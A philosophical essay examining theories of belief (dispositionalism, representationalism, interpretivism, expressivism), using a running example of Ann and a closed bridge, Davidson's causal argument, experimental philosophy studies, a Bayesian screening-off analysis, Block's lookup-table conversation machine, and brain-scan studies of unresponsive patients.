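Dennett rejects the idea of causation behind this argument. Suppose a restaurant puts a "Free Lunch" sign in its window. The sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, where fewer people can read it, and changing its meaning will affect the crowd much more than changing its typeface. We can establish this by the usual method of varying one thing and watching another. In Dennett's view, anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power, even if no one can state it in the language of physics.

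Dennett thinks that evolution and learning push minds towards sensible ways of reasoning, which may also explain why people with different brains behave similarly. In the same way, birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics because natural selection eliminated wings that didn't, although no bird has those principles written down inside it. Two people whose brains store the information that a bridge is closed quite differently will both take a detour, because both have learned to get to work. This explanation is plausible for detours but less helpful with finer details, such as why people sort cards more slowly under a negative instruction, where the form of a representation seems to matter.

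The remaining option, that representations underlie the dispositions, is less damaging than it sounds, because a dispositionalist can agree that a representation in Ann's head helps to explain why she has the dispositions of a believer and still say that believing consists in having those dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the dispute would then be close to verbal. It would not be entirely verbal, because the two sides would still disagree about whether someone who had the dispositions without the representation had the belief. Representationalists also have a causal problem of their own, which Schwitzgebel meant to show by asking which of Cynthia's many beliefs about beer sent her to the fridge.

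On balance, the objection shows that something inside Ann must explain the pattern, which few dispositionalists now deny, but not that this something has to be the belief.

### Do beliefs have stereotypes?

*Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (Moore and Botterill, 2023) raises what may be a harder problem. What someone does because of a belief depends on what else she believes and wants, as it did in Wright's case of the cold sea. Socrates, for example, drank hemlock knowing that it would kill him.

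Schwitzgebel would say that other things were not equal for Socrates. Moore and Botterill answer that this reply works only for a small and misleading set of examples. The belief that it is raining goes with taking an umbrella because most people want to stay dry. The belief that it is half past six in the morning has no typical effect. One person who holds it gets up to catch a train, another goes back to sleep, and people at an airport or on a battlefield would do other things. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any connection with what most people want, so its stereotype includes only that those who believe it will say so if they want to be informative. Greedy or short-tempered people have typical ways of behaving, but Moore and Botterill think that a belief is only information, which doesn't by itself incline anyone to do anything.

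The Napoleon example is less convincing than it looks because it leaves out most of the phenomenal and cognitive dispositions. Whatever her unrelated desires, someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will be surprised by a plaque in Paris marking the room where he died, infer that he died on an island, and doubt a novel that has him die in battle.

The example of half past six is more difficult. We can easily say what a commuter, a soldier or an insomniac would do on believing it, but we work this out by taking Dennett's intentional stance, asking what it would make sense for a person with that information and those aims to do, rather than by consulting a list of dispositions attached to the belief. So the argument counts against treating each belief as having its own separate stereotype, as a trait does, but not against the idea that a person's beliefs and desires together form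 a pattern. An interpretivist would identify Socrates' belief about the hemlock from his conduct only by also considering what he thought he owed to Athens. Dispositionalists would do well to adopt this part of interpretivism, even if they follow Posłajko in rejecting Curry's claim that beliefs depend on interpreters.

Moore and Botterill also complain that dispositionalists treat different kinds of in-between case alike. A man who has half forgotten an old friend's name has a problem of access, in Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's terms. Antonio, who feels sure of a higher power in church and doubts it in the seminar room, seems to have two conflicting beliefs. Saying only that each man partly fits a stereotype misses this difference. A full description of their dispositions would capture it, since a hint helps the first man and a change of place affects Antonio. But it wouldn't explain the difference,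 and representationalists can explain more of it.

### What could overturn an ascription

On either view, the best evidence about what Ann believes comes from varying her circumstances. Relevant evidence includes whether she avoids the bridge when she is tired as well as when she is alert, whether a colleague's plan to drive over it surprises her, and whether she infers that the bus will be late. Her saying that the bridge is closed counts too, but it is one disposition among many. Evidence from a wide range of situations is worth more than a lot of evidence from one, because a person could learn to answer a single question correctly without having the other dispositions.

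A brain scan could also be relevant. Suppose it showed that Ann's correct answers came from a habit triggered by the word "bridge" and unconnected with her planning. Her colleagues should then doubt that she believes the bridge is closed. On these views, the scan matters because it predicts that she would fail in situations where nobody has tested her. If she turned out not to fail in any of them, and also felt and reasoned as a believer would, she would have the belief, because believing consists of nothing more. The scan would only explain how she managed it. But nobody ever observes a complete pattern, so in practice a discovery about the brain could overturn almost any actual ascription by revealing a gap in the pattern.

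This fits awkwardly with Schwitzgebel's promise to give up dispositionalism if scientists find the structure behind a belief. If believing just is having the dispositions, it seems that no such finding should change his mind. Schwitzgebel partly explains this by saying that cognitive science is still too messy and uncertain for anyone to commit to a particular architecture. On the most natural reading, the discovery would give us a reason to change what we use the word "belief" for, as chemists changed the use of "gold", but would not show that people with all the right dispositions had lacked the belief.

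Both views would be in more danger if what people say, do, feel and infer turned out to be largely unrelated, even on mundane subjects like bridges. Both assume that a person's dispositions are connected, so that someone who learns how Ann talks about the bridge can predict how she will drive, what will surprise her and what she will infer. Without those connections, mentioning people's beliefs would save an interpreter nothing over listing the facts one by one, and by Dennett's own test there would be no pattern for the word "belief" to describe.

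## Whether ordinary ascriptions describe inner causes or do something else

Several positions on belief depend on what people mean when they ascribe one. Toon's position requires that speakers have in mind a picture of an inner note, Posłajko's that they infer a stored inner cause, and Slors's that they mean only that someone would behave in certain ways, so the three can't all be right. The main evidence for semantic realism, the view that ascriptions purport to describe inner causes, is how people use the word "because".

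### Davidson's argument from "because"

Suppose Ann has two reasons to take the detour. She believes that the bridge is closed, and she believes that the detour passes a good bakery. This morning she takes it because of the bridge, without thinking about the bakery. Either belief would make the detour sensible, but only her belief about the bridge explains why she takes it.

Davidson thought that cases like this show that reasons are causes. In a 1963 paper he used the term "primary reason" for a belief combined with a favourable attitude, such as Ann's belief that the detour will get her to work and her desire to get there. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly as follows:

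1. Someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.
2. So when we say that she did it because she had that reason, we mean more than that she had it and that it made the action sensible.
3. The only good account of what more we mean is that the reason caused the action.

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers were once convinced that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of his kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for changing their minds.

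Davidson's conclusion was weaker than people often suppose. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, points out that Davidson took beliefs to be dispositions, not events that could set someone moving. The cause of the action is an event closely connected with the belief, such as Ann's remembering the email. Davidson also accepted that it isn't enough for a belief and desire to cause an action. He imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His belief and desire cause the movement, but he doesn't let go for that reason. The belief and desire must cause the action "in the right way", and Speaks asks whether this leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. It does leave a gap, but the account may still be right that there is a cause.

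Ryle had already offered a different reading. "The glass broke because a stone hit it" reports an event that caused the breaking. "The glass broke when the stone hit it because it was brittle" tells us only that the glass was the sort of thing that shatters when struck, and doesn't report a further event. For Ryle, "Ann took the detour because she believed the bridge was closed" is like the remark about brittleness. Schwitzgebel makes much the same point for present-day dispositionalists.

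Curry explains the difference using Ned Hall's distinction between two kinds of causation, dependence and production. An event depends on something if the event would not have happened without it. Something produces an event if it belongs to the process that brings the event about. Nearly everyone accepts that Ann's detour depended on one of her beliefs. Curry asks whether ordinary speakers also think the belief was part of the process that produced the detour.

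To answer Davidson, Curry has to explain how "because" can single out one reason without saying that the reason produced the action. In Curry's example, Patrick believes that Soylent, a meal-replacement drink, is both filling and delicious, but today he goes to the fridge for a bottle because it is filling. Curry thinks this looks puzzling only if we describe the action in too little detail. Patrick walks to the fridge hungrily, not gluttonously, and this manifests his belief that Soylent is filling but not his belief that it is delicious.

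This doesn't seem to solve the problem, because we still need to say what made Patrick's walk a hungry one. The obvious answer is that hunger, not a love of the taste, got him off the couch. Curry could say instead that the walk depended on his hunger, since Patrick would have stayed on the couch if he had thought the drink wouldn't be filling. But dependence sometimes gives the wrong answer. Suppose that if Ann hadn't known about the bridge, she would have thought of the bakery and taken the detour anyway. Then her taking the detour didn't depend on her belief about the bridge, yet she still took it because of the bridge.

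A follower of Ryle can point to finer differences in Ann's dispositions, such as that she drove past the bakery without slowing down and wouldn't have minded hearing that it had shut. This is a reasonable answer, but those differences look like evidence of what was going on in Ann when she chose her route, which is what Davidson thought "because" was about. So his argument gives fairly good support to the idea that "because" refers to some process in Ann, but much less to the idea that it refers to a stored item.

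Posłajko defends the causal reading as the simpler one. We say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded, and that a woman quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health. He thinks we should assume that "because" works the same way in both sentences unless we have evidence that it doesn't. Bantegnie had objected that "because" often isn't causal, as in "7 is prime because it is divisible only by 1 and itself". Posłajko answers that we can know such explanations by reasoning alone, but nobody could work out why someone took a detour that way. He also asks his critics to offer a better model.

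Ryle's brittle glass seems to be one. Reasoning alone wouldn't tell us that a glass broke because it was brittle and not because the stone was enormous. Posłajko could reply that people who call a glass brittle assume that something in its structure makes it so. They probably do, and they may think of beliefs in the same way. In that case, they ascribe a belief to someone based on what she does and would do, and assume that something inside her explains this behavior, but have no view about what that is.

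### Experiments on how people explain actions

Curry complains that psychologists who think people treat beliefs as inner causes usually cite Davidson rather than an experiment. By about age four, most children can predict what someone with a false belief will do, so they must understand that people act on how they take the world to be. But a child could understand this without thinking of the belief as an inner cause.

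Other experiments directly study how people explain behaviour. Bertram Malle found that the more intentional people think a behaviour is, the more likely they are to explain it by the person's reasons. In Henry Wellman's studies, preschoolers gave physical explanations for movements that had physical causes, and psychological explanations for nearly every intended action. Curry takes these findings to fit Ryle's view that we ascribe beliefs to make sense of what people do, not to say what produced it. However, people can distinguish two kinds of explanation and still think that both give causes, just as a mechanic distinguishes electrical faults from mechanical ones but knows that either can stop a car.

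Curry also relies on experiments by Tania Lombrozo, who asked people how far various agents had caused an outcome. In some of her stories, the outcome depended on two agents, only one of whom had any physical connection with it. If both had acted intentionally, people rated them as causes to nearly the same degree. Curry infers that when people explain intentional behaviour, they care about dependence and show no clear interest in production. But people were rating how far an agent caused an outcome, not whether a belief caused an agent to act. Someone could easily think both that a person who deliberately lets a fire burn is a cause of the damage and that the person's beliefs produced the decision to let it burn.

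Curry concedes that Davidson's conclusion may still be true, and argues only that it adds an assumption nobody has evidence for. Posłajko says the same about his opponents. Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either of them, since Curry wants to avoid an extra claim about what people take beliefs to be and Posłajko wants to avoid an extra meaning of "because".

### Hart's verdicts and Geach's objection

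Ryle and Davidson agree that someone who ascribes a belief is describing the believer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1949 that some statements about what people do are not primarily descriptions. When a judge rules that a field belongs to Smith, the judge relies on facts about the field but is giving Smith a right, not reporting a further fact. Hart thought that saying "He did it" similarly holds someone responsible. The statement stands unless the person has a defence, such as that it was an accident or that he was mistaken about what he was doing. On this view, a court that finds that a man acted intentionally is finding that none of the defences applies, rather than detecting something extra in his mind.

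Peter Geach replied in 1960 with an objection that applies to any view of this kind. Consider this argument:

1. If Ann believes that the bridge is closed, she will leave home early.
2. Ann believes that the bridge is closed.
3. So she will leave home early.

Someone who asserts only the first sentence leaves open whether Ann has the belief, so they are not ascribing it to her, holding her responsible for anything or committing her to anything. But the argument is valid, so "Ann believes that the bridge is closed" must mean the same in both premises. Its meaning therefore can't consist in what a speaker does by asserting it on its own. Hart said in 1968 that he no longer thought the main claims of his view defensible.

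One reply is that a statement can confer or recognise a status, and that statuses can appear in conditionals. An umpire who calls a tennis ball out decides the point, but we can still say "if that ball was out, she has lost the match". Likewise, if believing that the bridge is closed means being committed to its being closed, we can say what follows if Ann has that commitment. This answers Geach, but the ascription is then still a description, though of Ann's standing among other people rather than of her brain. Someone who only wants to reject semantic realism can accept this.

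A stricter expressivist, who denies that ascriptions describe anything, must explain the conditional as an attitude too. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard developed such explanations for moral language. Roughly, to accept the first premise is to rule out combining the view that Ann believes the bridge is closed with the expectation that she will leave at the usual time. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion then has conflicting attitudes, much as two plans can conflict. This works for simple cases, but the expressivist needs a similar explanation for every other construction, and negation is already difficult. A speaker who says that Ann doesn't believe the bridge is closed is doing more than declining to say that she does, and it isn't obvious which further attitude the speaker is expressing.

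The reply with the fewest drawbacks separates what a sentence says from what people use it to do. "The ice is thin" describes the ice, and people say it to warn each other. Likewise, "You believe the bridge is closed", said to Ann, could describe her even if the speaker is using it to complain about her driving. Geach's objection doesn't affect this view, because the view gives the sentence the same content wherever it occurs. But someone who adopts it can no longer conclude that ascriptions don't describe inner causes merely from the fact that people use them to criticise and persuade.

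### Commitments, and making people predictable

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives the most developed account of ascriptions as ways of keeping track of commitments. As Zawidzki explains it, people who talk to one another are playing a game of giving and asking for reasons. Ascribing a belief to someone places her in the game by treating her as committed to some claims and entitled to others. Zawidzki's suggestion that believing something is a social role comes from this account. Brandom also has an answer to Geach, because he takes the meaning of a sentence to be its role in inference, and the sentence has that role whether someone asserts it or puts it after "if".

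Zawidzki thinks that our treatment of contrary evidence supports this picture. Suppose a man says that his team will lose and then bets on it to win. We can conclude that he doesn't believe what he said, but we can also demand that he explain himself or change his bet. A compulsive smoker may keep ascribing to himself an intention not to smoke, although he smokes every day. By contrast, someone who thinks he has COVID and then tests negative has to withdraw the hypothesis, and he can't hold anyone responsible for the mismatch. Zawidzki's claim that contrary behaviour never forces us to withdraw an ascription of belief is too strong. If the man bets on his team every week and is plainly delighted with the odds, his friends will stop asking for an explanation and decide that he never meant what he said. Zawidzki accepts that ascriptions may also be causal hypotheses, but argues that they are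 not only that.

Víctor Fernández Castro defends an expressivist version of the idea in *Folk Psychology Without Metaphysics* (2023) and a later paper. On his view, ascribing a belief to someone expresses an evaluation of what she ought to say, infer and do, not a hypothesis about her inner workings. If so, neuroscience could not refute what people claim when they ascribe beliefs, and a brain scan could no more show that Ann lacks the belief than that she never signed a lease. This is hard to accept in the case of the driver who forgot, because people who wonder whether she believes the bridge is closed seem to be wondering about her and not only about how to judge her.

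Victoria McGeer and Zawidzki emphasise how the practice of ascribing beliefs and desires shapes the people who take part in it. A chess player's moves are easier to predict once we know that she has learned the rules and plays by them. McGeer thinks that people similarly learn to behave as someone with beliefs and desires should, and that others correct them when they don't. On this view, our predictions succeed partly because we have trained each other to behave as predicted.

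In a 1975 experiment, Richard Miller, Philip Brickman and Diana Bolen showed that describing people can change them. They had one class of ten-year-olds told repeatedly that they were neat and tidy, and another class told that they ought to be. The children told they were tidy dropped less litter. The study was small and concerned a trait, not a belief, so it doesn't show that ascriptions of belief have the same effect. Even if they do, they may still describe inner causes. If the teachers' words gave the children a lasting inner state that made them pick up litter, "you are tidy" would become a true description of that state. The view that ascriptions shape people explains why it is useful to ascribe beliefs, but leaves open what we say about someone when we do.

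A student might believe that 3 is greater than 2 and 2 greater than 1, but also that 3 is less than 1. If a teacher points out the inconsistency, the student will usually change his mind. Kozak argues in *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?* that norms of rationality could not affect what people do in this way unless beliefs were real, separately identifiable causes that the norms could act through. Something in the student must respond to the correction, but it might be a large set of trained dispositions, none of which is the belief that 3 is less than 1. So the argument supports inner causes without showing that they match our ascriptions one to one.

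### The chairman who didn't care

If people use talk of minds partly to hold one another responsible, we might expect their moral opinions to affect what they say about minds. Joshua Knobe tested this in 2003 with 78 people in a public park in Manhattan. Half of them read about a company whose vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

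Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he helped it intentionally. In both stories he foresees the side effect and doesn't care about it, so one would expect similar answers if "intentionally" only described his state of mind.

The result is robust. The replication project *Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated the experiment with nearly 8,000 people in many countries and found a difference of 1.75 standard deviations between the two groups, larger than the 1.45 in Knobe's own data. James Beebe (2013) reported a similar asymmetry for belief. People were more willing to say that the chairman believed the programme would have the side effect if the side effect was bad.

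Knobe concludes that moral judgement is part of how people ordinarily understand intentional action. Others reply that the concept is purely descriptive and that people misapply it because they want to blame the chairman. But the desire to blame can't be the whole explanation, because Knobe found the same pattern in a story where the side effect was to break a racial law in Nazi Germany, and his participants would hardly have blamed anyone for that. Richard Holton suggested an explanation that fits both cases. Someone who knowingly breaks a rule breaks it intentionally, but following a rule intentionally requires being guided by it, and the chairman who helped the environment was guided only by profit. If Holton is right, the answers do reflect a difference in the chairman, namely in his relation to a rule.

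People are also much less willing to say that it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment than that he harmed it intentionally. So the effect is stronger for "intentionally", which classifies actions, Hart's subject, than for "intention", which seems to name a state of mind. Even where norms clearly affect a word's use, the word may still describe something. For example, whether a woman is tall for a basketball player depends on a standard, but someone who calls her that still tells us something about her height.

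### What people say when words and actions conflict

*Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017) reports how 5,788 people in 22 countries responded to a story about Don, who has Capgras delusion. After a brain injury, he tells everyone that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat with her or sleep in the same bed, and in the other he goes on living with her as before. 91% of people said he believed she was an impostor when his behaviour fitted his words, and 80% said so when it didn't.

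Rose and colleagues propose that people everywhere rank the evidence, so that if someone sincerely asserts something, people ascribe the belief and disregard what else that person does. The results don't quite support "disregard", because the conflicting behaviour made a significant difference at 16 of the 26 sites. In Guangzhou, China, it lowered the share of participants who ascribed the belief by 34 percentage points. Participants also had to say either that Don believed it or that he didn't, so nobody could answer that he half believed it.

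These answers are evidence that, in ordinary usage, believing something doesn't require acting on it. They don't show whether people were describing an inner cause. People may have taken Don's words as a sign of something inside him, or they may have thought he committed himself to the belief by stating it.

The choice of verb may matter too. In *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), Neil Van Leeuwen, Kara Weisman and Tanya Luhrmann asked people in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu to complete sentences by choosing a verb. In all five places, people tended to use different verbs for religious and matter-of-fact beliefs, even when the content stayed the same and only the context changed. In English, they tended to use "believe" for religious beliefs and "think" for matter-of-fact ones. Philosophers use "believe" for both. So when a survey asks whether Don "believes" that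 his wife is an impostor, some participants may take the question to be about his convictions, and might answer differently if asked what he "thinks".

### Other cultures and the grammar of "believe"

Posłajko admits that by "folk" he means educated Western people of today. Kalis, in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)*, argues that even they have no serious commitment to inner causes, and that people in many other communities understand each other while hardly mentioning such causes. Kalis cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who found words for knowing and wanting in every language she studied but not words for believing or intending. The nearest Russian verb to "believe", *sčitat'*, suggests an opinion that someone has taken time to form. According to Anna Gladkova, unlike the English verb, it doesn't imply that the person is willing to argue for the opinion and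 open to changing it. Matthew Carey found that people in some communities in the Moroccan High Atlas generally explain what someone did by his other behaviour or his appearance (for instance, that he is unshaven) rather than by what he thinks.

This is good evidence that people can get along with others without talking about beliefs, but weaker evidence about what they take minds to be. Carey doesn't say that these communities have no idea of an inner life, and thinks that people couldn't understand even simple sentences without crediting the speaker with some intention. Kalis also cites Lawrence Rosen's observation that some oppressed communities act as if they had no inner lives, to protect their culture from hostile outsiders. People can hardly hide their thoughts on purpose unless they think they have some. Rose and colleagues report much the same pattern in nearly all of the 17 languages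 they tested, using the standard translations of "believe", though this doesn't show that the translations meant exactly the same thing.

Kalis suspects that Westerners who think of beliefs as inner causes got the idea from theories in philosophy and psychology, much as people now say they are sad because their serotonin is low. Posłajko suggests the reverse, that philosophers and psychologists took the idea from their culture. He calls this speculation, and Kalis has no direct evidence for her view either. Historians might be able to test both views by looking at how people explained each other's actions in letters and court records written before these theories spread.

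Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, argues that the grammar of our language makes us seem committed to beliefs as separate inner objects. We often grasp a person's whole outlook at once, including what she has noticed, what she fears and what she is about to do. To tell someone else about it, we have to divide it into nouns and clauses, such as "she believes that they know" and "she is worried", which makes it look as if we had found two separate things in her. Komorowska-Mach compares this with saying that branches break because it is windy. The remark is a true causal claim about the weather, but nobody infers from it that there is an object called windiness. If people thought of beliefs as separate objects, we would also expect them to ask exactly how many beliefs someone has about a bridge, but they never do.

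Posłajko replies that people can think of beliefs as lasting states, somehow stored until the right circumstances activate them, without thinking of them as objects. Ordinary speech gives him some support. We say that Ann still believed the bridge was closed while she was asleep, and that something "brought it back to her". But we also say that a sleeping man still owes someone money, and we don't think he stores the debt in his head.

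Komorowska-Mach disagrees with Posłajko less than it first appears. Unlike Ryle, she thinks that people who ascribe beliefs presuppose real inner causes. She denies only that they presuppose a separate cause for each "that" clause. On this view, semantic realism is true in a weak form, because "Ann believes the bridge is closed" describes the inner condition that makes Ann act as she does, but doesn't describe it as having a distinct part with that content.

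### What usage can settle

The weak form of semantic realism fits the evidence best. It allows for Davidson's point that "because" singles out the reason that actually moved someone, without crediting ordinary speakers with a theory of how beliefs are stored, which they have shown little sign of holding. It also allows that they use ascriptions to criticise and commit one another. A better test would be to see which ascriptions people withdraw. Suppose they learned that Ann's brain has no separate state for the bridge, and that everything she knows about the roads depends on the same connections. If they withdrew the claim that she believes the bridge is closed, they had meant that she had a separate state, and otherwise they had not. Komorowska-Mach warns that surveys tend to impose a philosopher's concepts on respondents, so it would be better to observe whether people correct themselves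 without prompting than to ask them whether beliefs are "real".

The answer matters most to eliminativists. Ramsey and colleagues assume that beliefs, as ordinarily understood, are functionally discrete. If that assumption is wrong, discovering that human memory works like their network would not make ordinary ascriptions false. Posłajko, who defends minimal non-realism, could no longer say that the folk concept of belief is mistaken, but his claim that beliefs are not a natural kind would be unaffected.

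Even if people are clearly committed to separate inner causes, that would not settle what beliefs are, since they could be as wrong about beliefs as Ptolemy was about the planets. If they have no such commitment, a separate state in Ann's head could still make her take the detour. Finding out whether she has such a state would require studying Ann herself, because a study of how her colleagues talk can establish only what they claim about her.

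## When behaviour, words and inner structure disagree

Suppose that for weeks Ann has taken the detour and warned her colleagues about the bridge, but a brain study finds nothing that looks like stored information about it. Whether this is a reason to doubt that she believes the bridge is closed depends on what belief is. We can state the disagreement precisely with a little probability theory.

### Screening off

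Let B be the statement that Ann believes the bridge is closed. Let D be a complete description of her dispositions, covering everything she would do, feel and infer in any situation where the bridge matters. Let R be a finding about her inner workings. Anyone who thinks that belief depends only on surface facts has to accept this equation:

P(B | D, R) = P(B | D)

In other words, someone who already knows D shouldn't change their mind about B on learning R. Statisticians say that D "screens off" R from B. For example, a falling barometer is evidence that a storm is coming, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows the air pressure. A representationalist rejects the equation, because R might show that Ann has no representation of the right kind however well she fits the pattern.

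Accepting the equation doesn't by itself make someone a superficialist. A representationalist might think that nobody could have all of Ann's dispositions without the right representation, in which case R could never conflict with D. That is why Schwitzgebel defines superficialism as the view that surface facts constitute belief, not just that they always accompany it. The two views disagree about evidence only if a person's dispositions and representations can fail to match.

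Now for some numbers. An investigator starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ann believes the bridge is closed, and then sees her take the detour. Suppose the probability of her doing this is 0.9 if she believes it and 0.3 if she doesn't, since she might be going to the bakery. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that she believes it is now

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

The brain study then produces a result that has a probability of 0.2 if she has the belief and 0.8 if she doesn't, whichever way she drives. For a realist, the probability falls to

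(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) ≈ 0.43

A superficialist has to reason differently. If E is the behaviour observed so far, then

P(B | E, R) = Σ P(B | D) × P(D | E, R)

where the sum runs over all the complete patterns of dispositions that Ann might have. R appears only in the last term, so the brain study matters only as a clue to what Ann would do, feel and infer in situations that nobody has yet observed. It might be a very good clue, and a superficialist's probability could also fall to 0.43. The difference appears if the investigator keeps testing Ann and she passes every test. The superficialist becomes nearly certain that she has the belief, and the brain study stops mattering. The realist becomes more confident too, but still has to count the brain study against the belief, and might conclude that Ann is getting by on something else.

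The realist's calculation also depends on knowing what a stored belief would look like in the brain. In the blog post *Superficialism about Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2020) compared present theories of the architecture of belief to seventeenth-century theories that vortices carried the planets round the sun. If he is right, nobody can justify figures like 0.2 and 0.8 yet, and even a realist should rely mostly on behaviour for now.

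An investigator who starts with a probability of 0.5 that Ann held a belief doesn't know whether she held it, and can expect more evidence to help. But if Ann half believed, a dispositionalist could know every disposition she had on the morning she forgot the email and still decline to say that she believed or that she didn't. More evidence wouldn't help, because the word "believes" doesn't clearly apply. Whenever words, deeds and inner findings conflict, we therefore need to ask whether there is a hidden belief to find or only a mixed pattern to describe.

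The readings treat the evidence about Ann as follows.

| Reading | What supports "Ann believes the bridge is closed" | What defeats it | What is irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Representationalism | Signs of a stored representation that her planning and reasoning can use | Nothing stored, or something stored that plays no such role | Her fit with the usual pattern, once the inner facts are known |
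| Dispositionalism | Acting, feeling and reasoning like a believer in many situations | Missing dispositions that nothing excuses | The inner mechanism, once the pattern is known |
| Interpretivism | The ascription belongs to the account that makes best sense of her | A rival account that makes better sense of her without it | The inner mechanism, once her conduct and surroundings are known |
| Eliminativism | Only evidence that people have beliefs after all | The failure of belief as a scientific category | Anything peculiar to Ann |
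| Fictionalism | She acts as if she carried a note reading "bridge closed" | She doesn't act that way | Whether the ascription is literally true |
| Minimal non-realism | Her words and deeds meet the everyday standard for using the word | They fall short of it | Whether a single inner state causes them |
| Expressivism, in the version about commitments | She has committed herself, for example by telling colleagues | She has taken the commitment back, or never made it | The inner mechanism, and most lapses |

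### A normal surface with a strange interior

The best-known argument for examining a system's inner structure is in the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which describes a machine that can hold a sensible typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers list every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour and keep those that read as conversations in which one side's replies make sense. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string. When the judge replies, the machine repeats the process with strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

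Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", although it can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type. All the intelligence in the conversation belongs to the programmers, who thought of every clever remark in advance. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and whose play looks brilliant only to people who don't know his method.

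Block's argument is about intelligence, roughly in the sense of having thought or reason, but it seems to apply to belief too. If the judge asks for the capital of France, the machine will type "Paris" and answer any follow-up questions, yet most people would not say that it believes anything about Paris. If they are right, a finding about a system's inner structure can be enough to reject the claim that it has a belief, even when its behaviour is perfect.

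Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Someone typing 40 words a minute produces about 12,000 characters an hour. Claude Shannon estimated that each character of English carries roughly one bit of information, which would give about 2¹²⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁶⁰⁰, sensible strings of that length. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't answer Block, who needs only a possible case to refute a definition, but it affects what we should infer from behaviour. If a real system can converse sensibly about anything for an hour, it can't be doing so by looking up whole conversations.

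Shorter or narrower conversations are much weaker evidence. Block describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and replying with stock questions. It was about two hundred lines long, yet Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism can support the intuition that Block's machine has no beliefs, because he counts conscious experience, as well as behaviour, as part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up a belief. A device that only searches a list presumably feels no surprise and pictures nothing when it types "Paris", so it lacks much of the pattern. But we think it has no experiences largely because we know how it works, so dispositionalists also need evidence about inner structure to learn about the part of the pattern that nobody can observe from outside.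 Someone who counts only outward behaviour must either accept that the machine has beliefs or find something it can't do. Block tries to rule out the second option by imagining a robot whose senses register only a finite number of different inputs, so that programmers could in principle list its possible histories as well.

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) uses imaginary aliens to argue that a strange inner structure need not matter to whether a being has a desire. In one example, visitors from Beta Hydri will trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum. They say that molybdenum is more valuable, feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds, and picture the praise they will get at home. We know nothing about their inner structure, but it seems natural to say that they want molybdenum more than gold.

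These two cases are compatible, and Block also has an alien case. He imagines Martians who publish in our journals and enjoy our films, but process information differently from us. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of processing rules out intelligence, not that intelligence requires one particular kind. Applied to belief, this gives an attractive intermediate view, on which some kinds of internal processing rule out belief, but a believer's processing need not resemble ours. This view still conflicts with the screening-off equation if D covers only outward behaviour. If D includes experience, the conflict remains only if something could have all the experiences of a believer and still work like Block's machine, which is hard to imagine.

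Schwitzgebel also describes the reverse case, in which a future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in the belief box of a woman called Andi. But she says that newborn giraffes are probably no more than three feet tall, assumes that a six-foot giraffe in a photo is older, and is surprised when a zookeeper tells her the truth. Schwitzgebel thinks she clearly doesn't believe the sentence. But Mike Roche pointed out in a comment on Schwitzgebel's post that her behaviour is also a reason to doubt the scanner's reading. On Fodor's account, a sentence that never affects what she says, expects or infers isn't in her belief box.

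Mandelbaum holds that people automatically believe whatever they understand. Schwitzgebel (2022) points out in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* that, by this standard, someone who hears "dogs are made of paper" and rejects it as absurd still believes it, because the sentence is stored and starts to influence their thinking. They also still believe that dogs are not made of paper. If experiments show such an influence, psychologists will need a word for the stored sentence, but "belief" would be misleading. The person won't expect dogs to tear or burn easily, and a friend who was told that they "believe" the sentence would get almost every prediction about them wrong.

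### Patients who respond only on a scan

Doctors often test whether someone with a severe brain injury is aware by asking for a simple movement, such as squeezing a hand. Some patients who never respond to these requests still show the expected brain activity when asked to imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand. If they are following the instruction, they presumably intend to follow it.

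In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), Bodien, Allanson and colleagues studied 353 adults at six centres. They used fMRI (which tracks blood flow in the brain), EEG (which records electrical activity from the scalp), or both. Of the 241 patients who didn't visibly follow commands, 60 (25%) responded on at least one of these tests. Among the 79 who had both tests, 36 (46%) did.

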